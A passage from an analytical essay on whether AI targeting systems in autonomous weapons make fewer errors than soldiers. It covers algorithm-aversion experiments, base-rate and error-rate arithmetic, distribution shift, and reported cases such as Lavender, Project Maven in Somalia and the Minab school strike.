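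Riesen says that whether a weapon can reliably apply the judgments people have made in advance is an empirical question, and Dakota Digital Academy replies similarly to critics who say machines cannot tell fighters from civilians. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know that no machine could ever comply, but it also means that a defender has to show that a particular weapon does.

### The professionals' objections

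Clinicians resisted statistical rules long before anyone proposed using such rules in weapons. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) lists several objections that Meehl, Dawes and their coworkers reported hearing. One is that people learn from experience and rules do not. But experience made little difference to how experts compared with the rules, and an analyst can refit a rule to new records. Another is that rules cannot use qualitative information, but Wittman's scale did so in 1941 by scoring psychiatrists' impressions.

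A more philosophical objection is that statistics about groups do not apply to an individual. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered in 1989 that somebody forced to play Russian roulette only once would still have reason to choose a gun with one bullet over a gun with five. The same logic is also a reason not to trust the system too much. In the invented district, about 30 percent of the people the system marks are civilians, so each time the commander fires at a marked person, she takes about a 30 percent risk that the person is a civilian.

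Critics also call it dehumanizing to decide a person's future with a formula. Dawes's duty answers this objection well for patients and students, because a worse prediction harms them too. It is a less clear answer for the man on the roof, who may have a complaint about being killed by a machine, however accurate it is.

### What the experiments found

Most early explanations of the resistance rested on anecdotes. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one of them in five studies with 2,367 participants. They looked for *algorithm aversion*, people's preference for a human judge over a statistical rule even after they see that the rule does better.

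In the first study, participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the round that counted, some participants saw how their own predictions turned out for 15 students, some saw how the model's did, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

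The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

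The pattern was the same when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when they chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own work cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

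People do not start out distrusting algorithms, however. In Dietvorst's control groups, participants chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. In the first of their own six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward it:

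$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the algorithm's advice, and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. Somebody who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would typically have moved to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 149 if it came from people. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected the advice from people to have more influence.

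The preference weakened when participants chose between an algorithm and their own estimate, and among people with expertise. Seventy national security professionals relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate. The commander's officers resemble these professionals more than they do Dietvorst's students. They may also trust the system too much while it is new and too little after its first visible mistake.

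People sometimes abandon a better rule because they judge it against a performance goal, when the useful comparison is with the alternative. Chicago Booth Review describes a study in which participants stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their performance goal.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found another reason people resist in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which covers nine studies with 4,820 participants. The difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one mattered more to people than an equal difference between two bad forecasts. They therefore favored the method that seemed more likely to be almost exactly right, even if its results varied more. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error. A rule that is always off by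 4 gives a dissatisfaction of 2. An expert who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half gives an average dissatisfaction of 1.5, even though her average error is larger, at 4.5.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports the same tendency in 16 further studies. People in these experiments worried too little about large errors, which counts against a natural explanation of algorithm aversion, that people keep a human in charge because they fear a machine's rare large errors. But the errors were wrong numbers in a forecasting exercise, and people may feel differently when an error kills someone.

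### Decisions about life and death

Moral decisions seem to produce a different kind of resistance. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that included medical, legal, driving and military decisions. Participants disliked leaving such decisions to machines, even when the machine's decision had a good outcome. This aversion was associated with a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. The researchers also tried limiting the machine to advice and making it seem more expert or more able to feel. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

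The largest recent evidence on weapons comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, asking them to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings for two of these uses, and average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

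| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
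| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating was above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except the United Kingdom. Yet respondents in all nine countries agreed that machines should never make such decisions. The wording probably explains part of this conflict. The survey described a defense system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield," so readers could assume that it hits the right targets and that no civilians are nearby. The averages also come from partly different people. In Britain, 934 respondents gave an opinion on the general principle, but only 767 rated the defense system.

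Moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower support for the autonomous system, but had almost no connection with support for the six uses combined. Belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor, even for the autonomous system. Some of the support may therefore reflect people's experience with civilian software, which is poor evidence about a weapon. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask whether people would change their minds if the machine killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, so the survey cannot show how the public would answer the commander's question.

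### Mistakes and good reasons

It is a mistake to prefer soldiers to the machine because of an objection that applies at least as strongly to soldiers. Dietvorst's participants made this mistake when they lost confidence in the model over its errors but forgave their own larger ones. An officer would make it too if he rejected the system because it will sometimes kill a civilian, when his soldiers would do so more often. Demanding near-perfection only from the machine is the same mistake.

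The commander has more reason to doubt the test than the experiment's participants did. The experimenters knew how every student had done and drew the students in both rounds from the same pool, so a participant who saw the model do better in the first round had good reason to expect the same in the second. The commander's system was tested on people playing fighters, but she will use it against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form of the aversion, in which people prefer human judges without clear evidence about which does better. When the evidence is that uncertain, it can be prudent to prefer the judge whose weaknesses are familiar.

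Fear of large errors may also be reasonable, though it does not seem to explain how people behaved in the forecasting studies. A bad prediction about a student cost a participant one dollar at most. A fault in software that controls a hundred drones could kill many people before anyone noticed, and the average result of an ordinary trial might not reveal it.

People's wish for somebody to answer for a decision is a reason to object to a machine making it, but not a soldier, because a court can question and punish the soldier. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. When the decision was made by an AI, 72 percent were comfortable morally judging the AI, but only 51 percent were comfortable judging an autonomous drone that made it. Even people willing to blame a machine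 may want a person who can explain the decision and face the consequences.

Many people would also feel better with some control over the machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That helps explain why a human veto appeals to people, but its appeal is not evidence that it saves lives.

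Experiments on trust cannot show whether the commander's doubts are justified. That depends on whether her trial measured the right errors, whether its results would hold in war, how bad the system's worst failures could be, and whether a soldier controlling the switch would prevent them. Good answers to these questions would still not settle whether, morally, a person should make the decision and answer for it. She has to address her doubt about the trial first, because the duty to use the better judge applies only if she can know which one is better.

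## How anyone could know that a machine makes fewer targeting errors

The commander's trial produced one count of errors for the system and another for her soldiers. Before she relies on these counts, she needs to know what the organizers counted as an error, how they established the truth, how they chose the cases, and which soldiers they compared with the system. Premise 2 of the fewer-errors argument depends on all four. A careful organizer can provide this information in a staged trial, but it is much harder to get in a war.

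### What counts as an error

In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) explains that the intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the mistake. The GPS-guided bomb hit the coordinates it was given, so the three wrongful deaths would count as a targeting error only if the whole strike were assessed, including the choice of coordinates.

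*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if the survivor's account is true, somebody then wrongly decided that the people in it were enemies.

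Software that spots vehicles and software that ranks people by suspicion fail in different ways, so a low error rate for one is no evidence about the other. An error rate has to refer to a particular system doing a particular step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against general claims about military AI for this reason.

### Which soldiers

Whether a machine makes fewer errors also depends on which people it is compared with. In 1994 American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, because they thought the helicopters were Iraqi. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same plane did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. A machine might easily make fewer errors than pilots who have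 to decide in moments with bad information. It would be harder to improve on analysts and lawyers who have weeks to study a building, although such teams also make mistakes, as they did in Belgrade.

A fair baseline therefore specifies the soldiers' training, how rested they are, which sensors they have and how long they have to decide. Guessing how much these matter is risky. The University of Haifa's *The Effects of Time Limitations on Target Identification* reports that, in an experiment with 36 expert image analysts, those who saw an image for only four seconds identified targets as well as those who had longer, even when the image was poor. A trial that gave soldiers four seconds per image might be fair for this task, but not for working out whose side a man was on from his phone calls.

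In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, the ethicist Christian Enemark objects on moral grounds to the usual baseline, writing that advocates of autonomous weapons tend to use "the record of human frailty rather than the potential for human improvement." The objection has less force for the commander, because the civilians in her district will face the soldiers she has now, than for a government deciding what to buy. Better communication between two controllers might have saved the 26 people in Iraq, so a government should also compare the machine with soldiers who have received a similar investment in training and equipment.

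### One system, four error rates

Even with a clear definition of error, the same performance can look excellent or terrible. Suppose 2 percent of a town's 100,000 people are fighters. A system finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians. It therefore flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fighters and 980 of the 98,000 civilians.

| What is measured | Number of errors | Error rate |
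|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the town | 1,180 of 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Fighters missed | 200 of 2,000 | 10% |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 980 of 98,000 | 1% |
| Civilians among the people flagged | 980 of 2,780 | 35% |

The system's maker could truthfully advertise that it is right about 98.8 percent of people. This would be a poor guide for an army that planned to shoot everyone it flagged, because about one in three of them would be civilians. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of fighters the system finds and $f$ the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of civilians among the people flagged is

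$$\frac{f(1-b)}{s\,b + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.98}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.98} \approx 0.35$$

The civilian term is large because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small fraction of the civilians can outnumber most of the fighters. As in the commander's district, the figure depends on the base rate. It does not determine how sure a soldier must be before killing someone, which is a moral question.

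### How the number of strikes matters

A machine with a lower error rate can still cause more wrongful deaths if it finds targets faster. Suppose soldiers carry out 50 strikes and hit the wrong person in 10 percent of them, or five strikes. If a machine hits the wrong person in only 4 percent of its strikes but finds enough targets for 500, it hits the wrong person 20 times.

Whether the soldiers or the machine did better depends on what their errors are divided by. Suppose each worked to stop rocket attacks in a district with 10,000 civilians, and the soldiers put 10 rocket crews out of action while the machine put 50.

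| Measure | Soldiers | Machine | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes per 100 strikes | 10 | 4 | Machine |
| Wrong strikes per 10,000 civilians exposed | 5 | 20 | Soldiers |
| Wrong strikes per rocket crew put out of action | 0.5 | 0.4 | Machine |

The last result depends on whom the machine's extra strikes killed. If most of them killed lookouts and porters, and the machine put only 30 crews out of action, its rate would be 0.67 and the soldiers would do better. The rate per strike is enough only if the army would carry out the same strikes either way, in which case two in every 50 would be wrong instead of five. But armies buy these systems partly to attack more targets. In Gault (2026), *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, the Red Cross lawyer Laurent Gisel warns that "targets are created at higher speed and higher frequency," and says this makes him worry about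 how much control people keep.

American strikes in Somalia show why the choice of measure matters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that Project Maven's software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures for the two years on either side of that date. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths tripled mostly because there were more strikes, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

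The figures don't show that the software caused the increase. Shortly before the software arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, nobody outside it can separate the software's effect from that of the looser rules. For the same reason, the figures can't show that the software made strikes more accurate but the looser rules hid the improvement.

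### Who classifies the dead

Each of these rates depends on somebody finding out whether the dead were civilians. The official answer often comes from the force that killed them, which has the footage but also an interest in the result. After the Barisha strike, the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Who counts as a lawful target can determine the whole error rate. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026), but that count excludes everyone killed in its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon says these strikes killed no civilians, and that some government officials called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke." The error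 rate for these strikes could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on how many of the people killed were civilians rather than lawful targets. Better cameras would not settle this if the disagreement is about who may lawfully be attacked.

Independent records make such claims easier to check. In the same report, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented that bombing campaign strike by strike (Airwars, 2026, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*). In Somalia, by contrast, the US command for Africa announced at least 104 strikes in the first eleven months of 2026 but had stopped sharing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

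Britain's system for recording civilian harm is also weak, according to an independent consultant's review for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry published a summary of the review as *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026). It has no central register of incidents or allegations. Its experts compare each allegation with strike records and dismiss most, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not there. Nobody systematically records the allegations or the reasons for dismissing them.

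In its defense, the ministry says it concentrates on preventing harm. It requires positive identification and advice from lawyers, watches targets for long periods and uses cautious estimates of civilian casualties. It says these measures have worked so well that it has had little need to develop its investigations. The precautions may well save lives. Many officials the consultant interviewed took the absence of credible allegations as evidence that they do, but this evidence is weak because the ministry does not keep track of allegations.

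Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026) points out that the ministry will not publish the full study, and argues that the gaps may breach Britain's legal and political commitments. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) connects the missing records to Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. Without a record of the mistakes British forces make now, the ministry could not show that a machine would make fewer.

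### The people nobody checks

Even perfect records of the dead would leave out everyone the army decided not to attack. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A parole board, for example, can't observe whether the prisoners it kept in prison would have reoffended if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how researchers therefore have to evaluate a new AI system with data produced by the decisions it would replace.

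Testing a machine only on past strikes can make it look better than it is. Suppose soldiers kill 100 people and investigators later establish that 20 were civilians. Engineers then run a targeting system on the same footage and find that it would have spared 15 of the 20. The system appears to cut civilian deaths from 20 to five. But it might also have marked as targets 40 civilians whom the soldiers left alone, for a total of 45. The test would miss those 40 because investigators looked only at the people the soldiers killed.

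Missed fighters are hard to count for a similar reason. In the town of 100,000, the system leaves 97,220 people unflagged, and 200 of them are fighters. If investigators checked 1,000 unflagged people at random, they would expect to find about two fighters, and finding one more or one fewer would change their estimate of the total by about half.

D'Amour's article introduces work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed better statistical methods for estimating a system's performance from selective data and tested them in a criminal justice setting. Such methods would help an army less than a court, because a court usually finds out whether a released defendant returned for trial, while an army may never learn anything more about a man its soldiers decided not to shoot.

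### Harm that nobody can score

There is no agreed right answer to whether an attack was proportionate, and counting the deaths cannot provide one. The treaty quoted in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* (Breeze, 2023) refers to harm that "may be expected," so an attack is judged by what the commander expected beforehand. If she reasonably believed a building was empty and ten people died, she may have acted lawfully. She may also have broken the law without hurting anyone, if she expected ten deaths for a trivial gain and the bomb failed to explode.

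A trial could still test the predictions that go into a targeting judgment. Suppose a commander wrote down how many civilians she expected each of 100 strikes to kill, and her estimates totaled 50. If independent investigators then counted 300 civilian deaths, her estimates were badly wrong, however valuable one thinks the targets were. The same test would work for a machine if someone saved its estimates before each strike.

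### Lavender

The best-known error rate for an AI targeting system comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark some 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Progressive Hub, their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Lavender rated people on their recorded features, much as Burgess's score rated parolees, and a high rating made someone a potential target.

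The officers said the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases. This figure came from the army's internal checks, and a report archived by the AI Incident Database says it is unclear how the army carried them out or whether the true rate was higher. To judge the figure, outsiders would need to know how the checkers chose their cases and what evidence they used. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence files as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes.

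The 10 percent appears to be the share of marked people who were not militants, which corresponds to the 35 percent in the invented town. To bring that 35 percent down to 10, the town's system would have to wrongly flag about one civilian in 500 instead of one in 100. Lavender may therefore have been quite selective. But at its scale, a 10 percent error rate would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, not counting relatives or neighbors killed in strikes on correctly marked people. The figure also came without a human baseline, so it cannot show whether officers would have made more mistakes choosing targets without Lavender.

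According to the +972 report, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that he was male. One officer told the reporters that he did this dozens of times a day and added nothing except a "stamp of approval." He said, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that most mistakes happened because Lavender identified suspects by their phones. If a suspect gave his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, that person could be bombed at home with his family. Checking the person's sex would not catch this error if the new owner was also male.

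The Israeli army denied the central claims, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

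The directives don't refute the officers, who were describing what people did in practice. But the testimony of six unnamed officers cannot establish an error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, though the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason to doubt their output but does not measure how often they err.

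### What a credible comparison would require

A good comparison would begin with a blind trial. Soldiers and the machine would judge the same cases with the same sensors and time limits, and both could decline to fire. The organizers would draw the cases from everyone the unit might see, including people no one would think of attacking. The people who determined the correct answers would not know whether a soldier or the machine had made each decision. The organizers would publish false positives and false negatives separately and identify the software version tested.

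A trial would also need enough cases. In the example of 50 strikes, five errors are consistent with a true error rate from about 4 to 21 percent. If the real rates were 10 percent for soldiers and 4 percent for the machine, a trial would need roughly 280 checked strikes for each to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

A trial with actors cannot replace evidence from war, but an army could collect some of that evidence without letting the machine kill anyone. Soldiers would make the decisions while the system silently recorded what it would have done. Investigators would then look into a random sample of the people watched, paying extra attention to cases where the soldiers and the system disagreed. This would reveal some civilians whom only the machine would have attacked. Before each actual strike, the army would save its estimate of civilian harm.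 It would also tell independent casualty recorders the time and place of the strike and whether AI had helped choose the target.

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 discussed above does not meet this standard. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia has outside casualty records and a period before the software arrived, but it lacks information about which strikes used AI. The British review examines procedures and the Pentagon's report counts deaths, but neither compares people with machines. Militaries may have run better trials in secret. Those would help the officers who can read the results, but the public could not check a government's claim that its machine makes fewer mistakes.

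The claim that autonomous weapons make fewer targeting errors than soldiers compares two error rates, so anyone who relies on it has to measure both. Defenders of these weapons can reply that soldiers' error rates in war are also unknown, and that nobody demands such evidence from soldiers. They are right that a lack of evidence about machines does not make soldiers accurate, but they still need both rates to support the comparison. A robotics professor proposed a similar burden of proof in Technology and Society in 2019. She argued that armies would be obliged to use autonomous weapons that were better than people at finding moving targets, but that manufacturers and militaries must first prove that they were, and that engineers did not yet know how to test for it.

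If the commander's trial used a fair sample and a realistic human baseline, she has good evidence that the system identifies people more accurately under trial conditions. She still lacks evidence that it would kill fewer civilians in her district, especially if she used it to carry out more strikes. She could begin to gather that evidence by running the system silently alongside her soldiers, who would still make every decision to fire.

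## When conditions of use differ from the test

The commander's trial took place in one location and one season, with actors playing the fighters. Premise 3 of the fewer-errors argument holds that her district is enough like the trial for the results to carry over. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives a standard definition of what it means for this to fail. Let $x$ be what the system receives, such as an image of a man, and $y$ the truth about him, fighter or civilian. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ is the probability of each combination of the two. *Distribution shift* is a difference between this distribution in the test and in use:

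$$p_{\text{test}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

Sometimes only the inputs change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Snow might have the same effect in the commander's district. The same people would count as fighters in January as in July, but few people in the system's data wore white camouflage, and the trial gives no evidence about how well the system recognizes those who do.

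The base rate of fighters can also change while fighters and civilians each look the same as before. This happens when a unit moves a system from a front-line town to one that most of the fighters have left.

In other cases, the same signs mean something different. In one valley, a man carrying a rifle after dark may nearly always be a fighter, while in the next valley shepherds carry rifles to protect their flocks. A system trained in the first valley would mistake these shepherds for fighters, and better cameras would not help because the images are already clear. Soldiers newly arrived from the first valley might make the same mistake until somebody told them about the shepherds.

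### A town with fewer fighters

In the town of 100,000 people described earlier, 35 percent of the people the system flagged were civilians. Suppose most of the fighters leave, and their share of the population falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The system still finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians.

| | 2% are fighters | 0.5% are fighters |
|---|---|---|
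| Fighters flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 450 of 500 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 of 98,000 | 995 of 99,500 |
| Civilians among the people flagged | 35% | 69% |
| Errors among everyone in the town | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The overall error rate improves slightly, yet more than two-thirds of the people flagged are now civilians. To bring their share back to 35 percent, the system would have to flag only about one civilian in 400. Its operators could raise the threshold for flagging someone, but the system would then miss more fighters. They would also first have to know that the base rate had fallen.

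They might try to work this out from the number of people flagged, which drops from 2,780 to 1,445. If $r$ is the share of the town that the system flags, and $s$ and $f$ are again the shares of fighters and civilians it flags, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.01445-0.01}{0.9-0.01} = 0.005$$

This gives the right answer only if $s$ and $f$ are the same as in the trial. Suppose all 2,000 fighters stayed but most learned to hide, so the system now finds 465 fighters and still flags 980 civilians. It again flags 1,445 people in total, but it misses 1,535 fighters instead of 50. Operators who saw only the count could not tell the two situations apart. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states the general result that, without true labels from the new setting or some assumption about the kind of shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the labels or how common each one is.

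### An enemy who adapts

Conditions can change naturally, as when it snows, or because an enemy is trying to defeat the targeting system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats the second case, *adversarial shift*, as a separate problem because somebody chooses the inputs to cause errors. An enemy can hide fighters from the system or make civilians resemble targets. A suspect who learns that an army tracks phones can give his phone to someone else. An army that knows a missile homes in on a certain type of radar can put an old transmitter of that type on a hospital roof.

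Camouflage already hides many targets from automatic targeting in Ukraine. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged." Livingstone also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that the software in Project Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fewer than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Current software is probably better, but a buyer who had seen only the clear-weather results would have expected twice the accuracy that the software had in bad weather.

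Camouflage and decoys fool people as well as automated systems. A trial held before a war cannot include tricks the enemy has yet to invent, and the more an army relies on a system, the more the enemy gains by studying it. Soldiers who discover a decoy can warn other units by radio the same day, but a model's developers may need new images and another round of training and testing before the model can recognize it.

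### Broken legs

In his 1954 book, Meehl discussed the best argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but somebody knows the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because too few of the professors in its data had one.

Meehl returned to the broken-leg example in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and answered that people should rarely rely on their own judgment if a tested formula exists. A broken leg is a plain fact with an almost certain effect, but most of the special circumstances that clinicians notice are much less clear. A clinician who is free to make exceptions may make too many.

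An invented example shows how few false alarms a person must raise to improve on a rule. Suppose a rule judges 1,000 cases. It gets 20 wrong because it lacks a decisive fact, and it is right in 90 percent of the other 980, so it makes 118 errors. A soldier who reviews its answers notices all 20 decisive facts and corrects those errors, but he also imagines a decisive fact in 5 percent of the other cases and reverses the rule's answer there too. Those reversals correct about five errors and introduce about 44, so the total rises to 137. He would improve on the rule only if he imagined a decisive fact in fewer than about 2.6 percent of the other cases.

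This calculation treats all errors as equal. If the soldier can only stop an attack, each false alarm means a missed chance to hit a fighter, while each real broken leg he notices may save a civilian. He could then be worth having even with a high rate of false alarms. Evidence about human vetoes is needed to judge whether soldiers with that power notice the decisive facts in time.

Modern AI also weakens Meehl's contrast. His formula used a short list of facts, whereas a model can receive the whole image, including the white flag or the child's schoolbag. But the model will respond correctly only if it learned during training what these things mean, and it has the fewest examples of rare facts.

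### A warning from hospitals

The health-records company Epic supplied many American hospitals with a model meant to give early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. It missed most of the patients who developed sepsis and produced many unnecessary alerts. Some of the gap may have come from Epic and the researchers defining sepsis differently, which is a measurement problem as much as a change in conditions. Epic later began offering a version that hospitals could train on their own patients.

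An army could not easily retrain a targeting system on local cases in this way, because it would often have no record of who had really been a fighter.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southeastern city of Minab. A preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated data, according to The New York Times (2026).

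The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. The Times found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Just Security notes that it also had a "years-long online presence."

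Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes a strike that came on a school day. Teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered two young relatives a ride, but they were waiting for their own father. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Nobody outside the military has established how many munitions hit the school.

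The US military had the information it needed to avoid this. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, so the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there produced the coordinates.

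The target-development software also alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to supply targets. Two of his sources cited "expediency" as the reason. The Pentagon's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites might have provided another check. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the office that updated them, told Associated Press that the lists were known to be out of date and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the updates.

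These accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials. An outside general submitted an investigation report to Central Command in April, and in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have caused it.

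The reported death toll also varies by source. Early American reports, such as one carried by Michigan Public (2026), gave figures close to those of Iranian officials. Airwars later spent months matching names to victims.

| Who gave the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day of the strike | Associated Press | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| US public radio, March | Michigan Public | At least 165 civilians |
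| Iranian officials, March | The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Airwars, by July | Associated Press | 157 to 168, including 123 named children |

The Airwars figures are the most dependable because the group identified 157 of the dead by name. They also make it unlikely that 168 children died. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

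### What is known about AI's part

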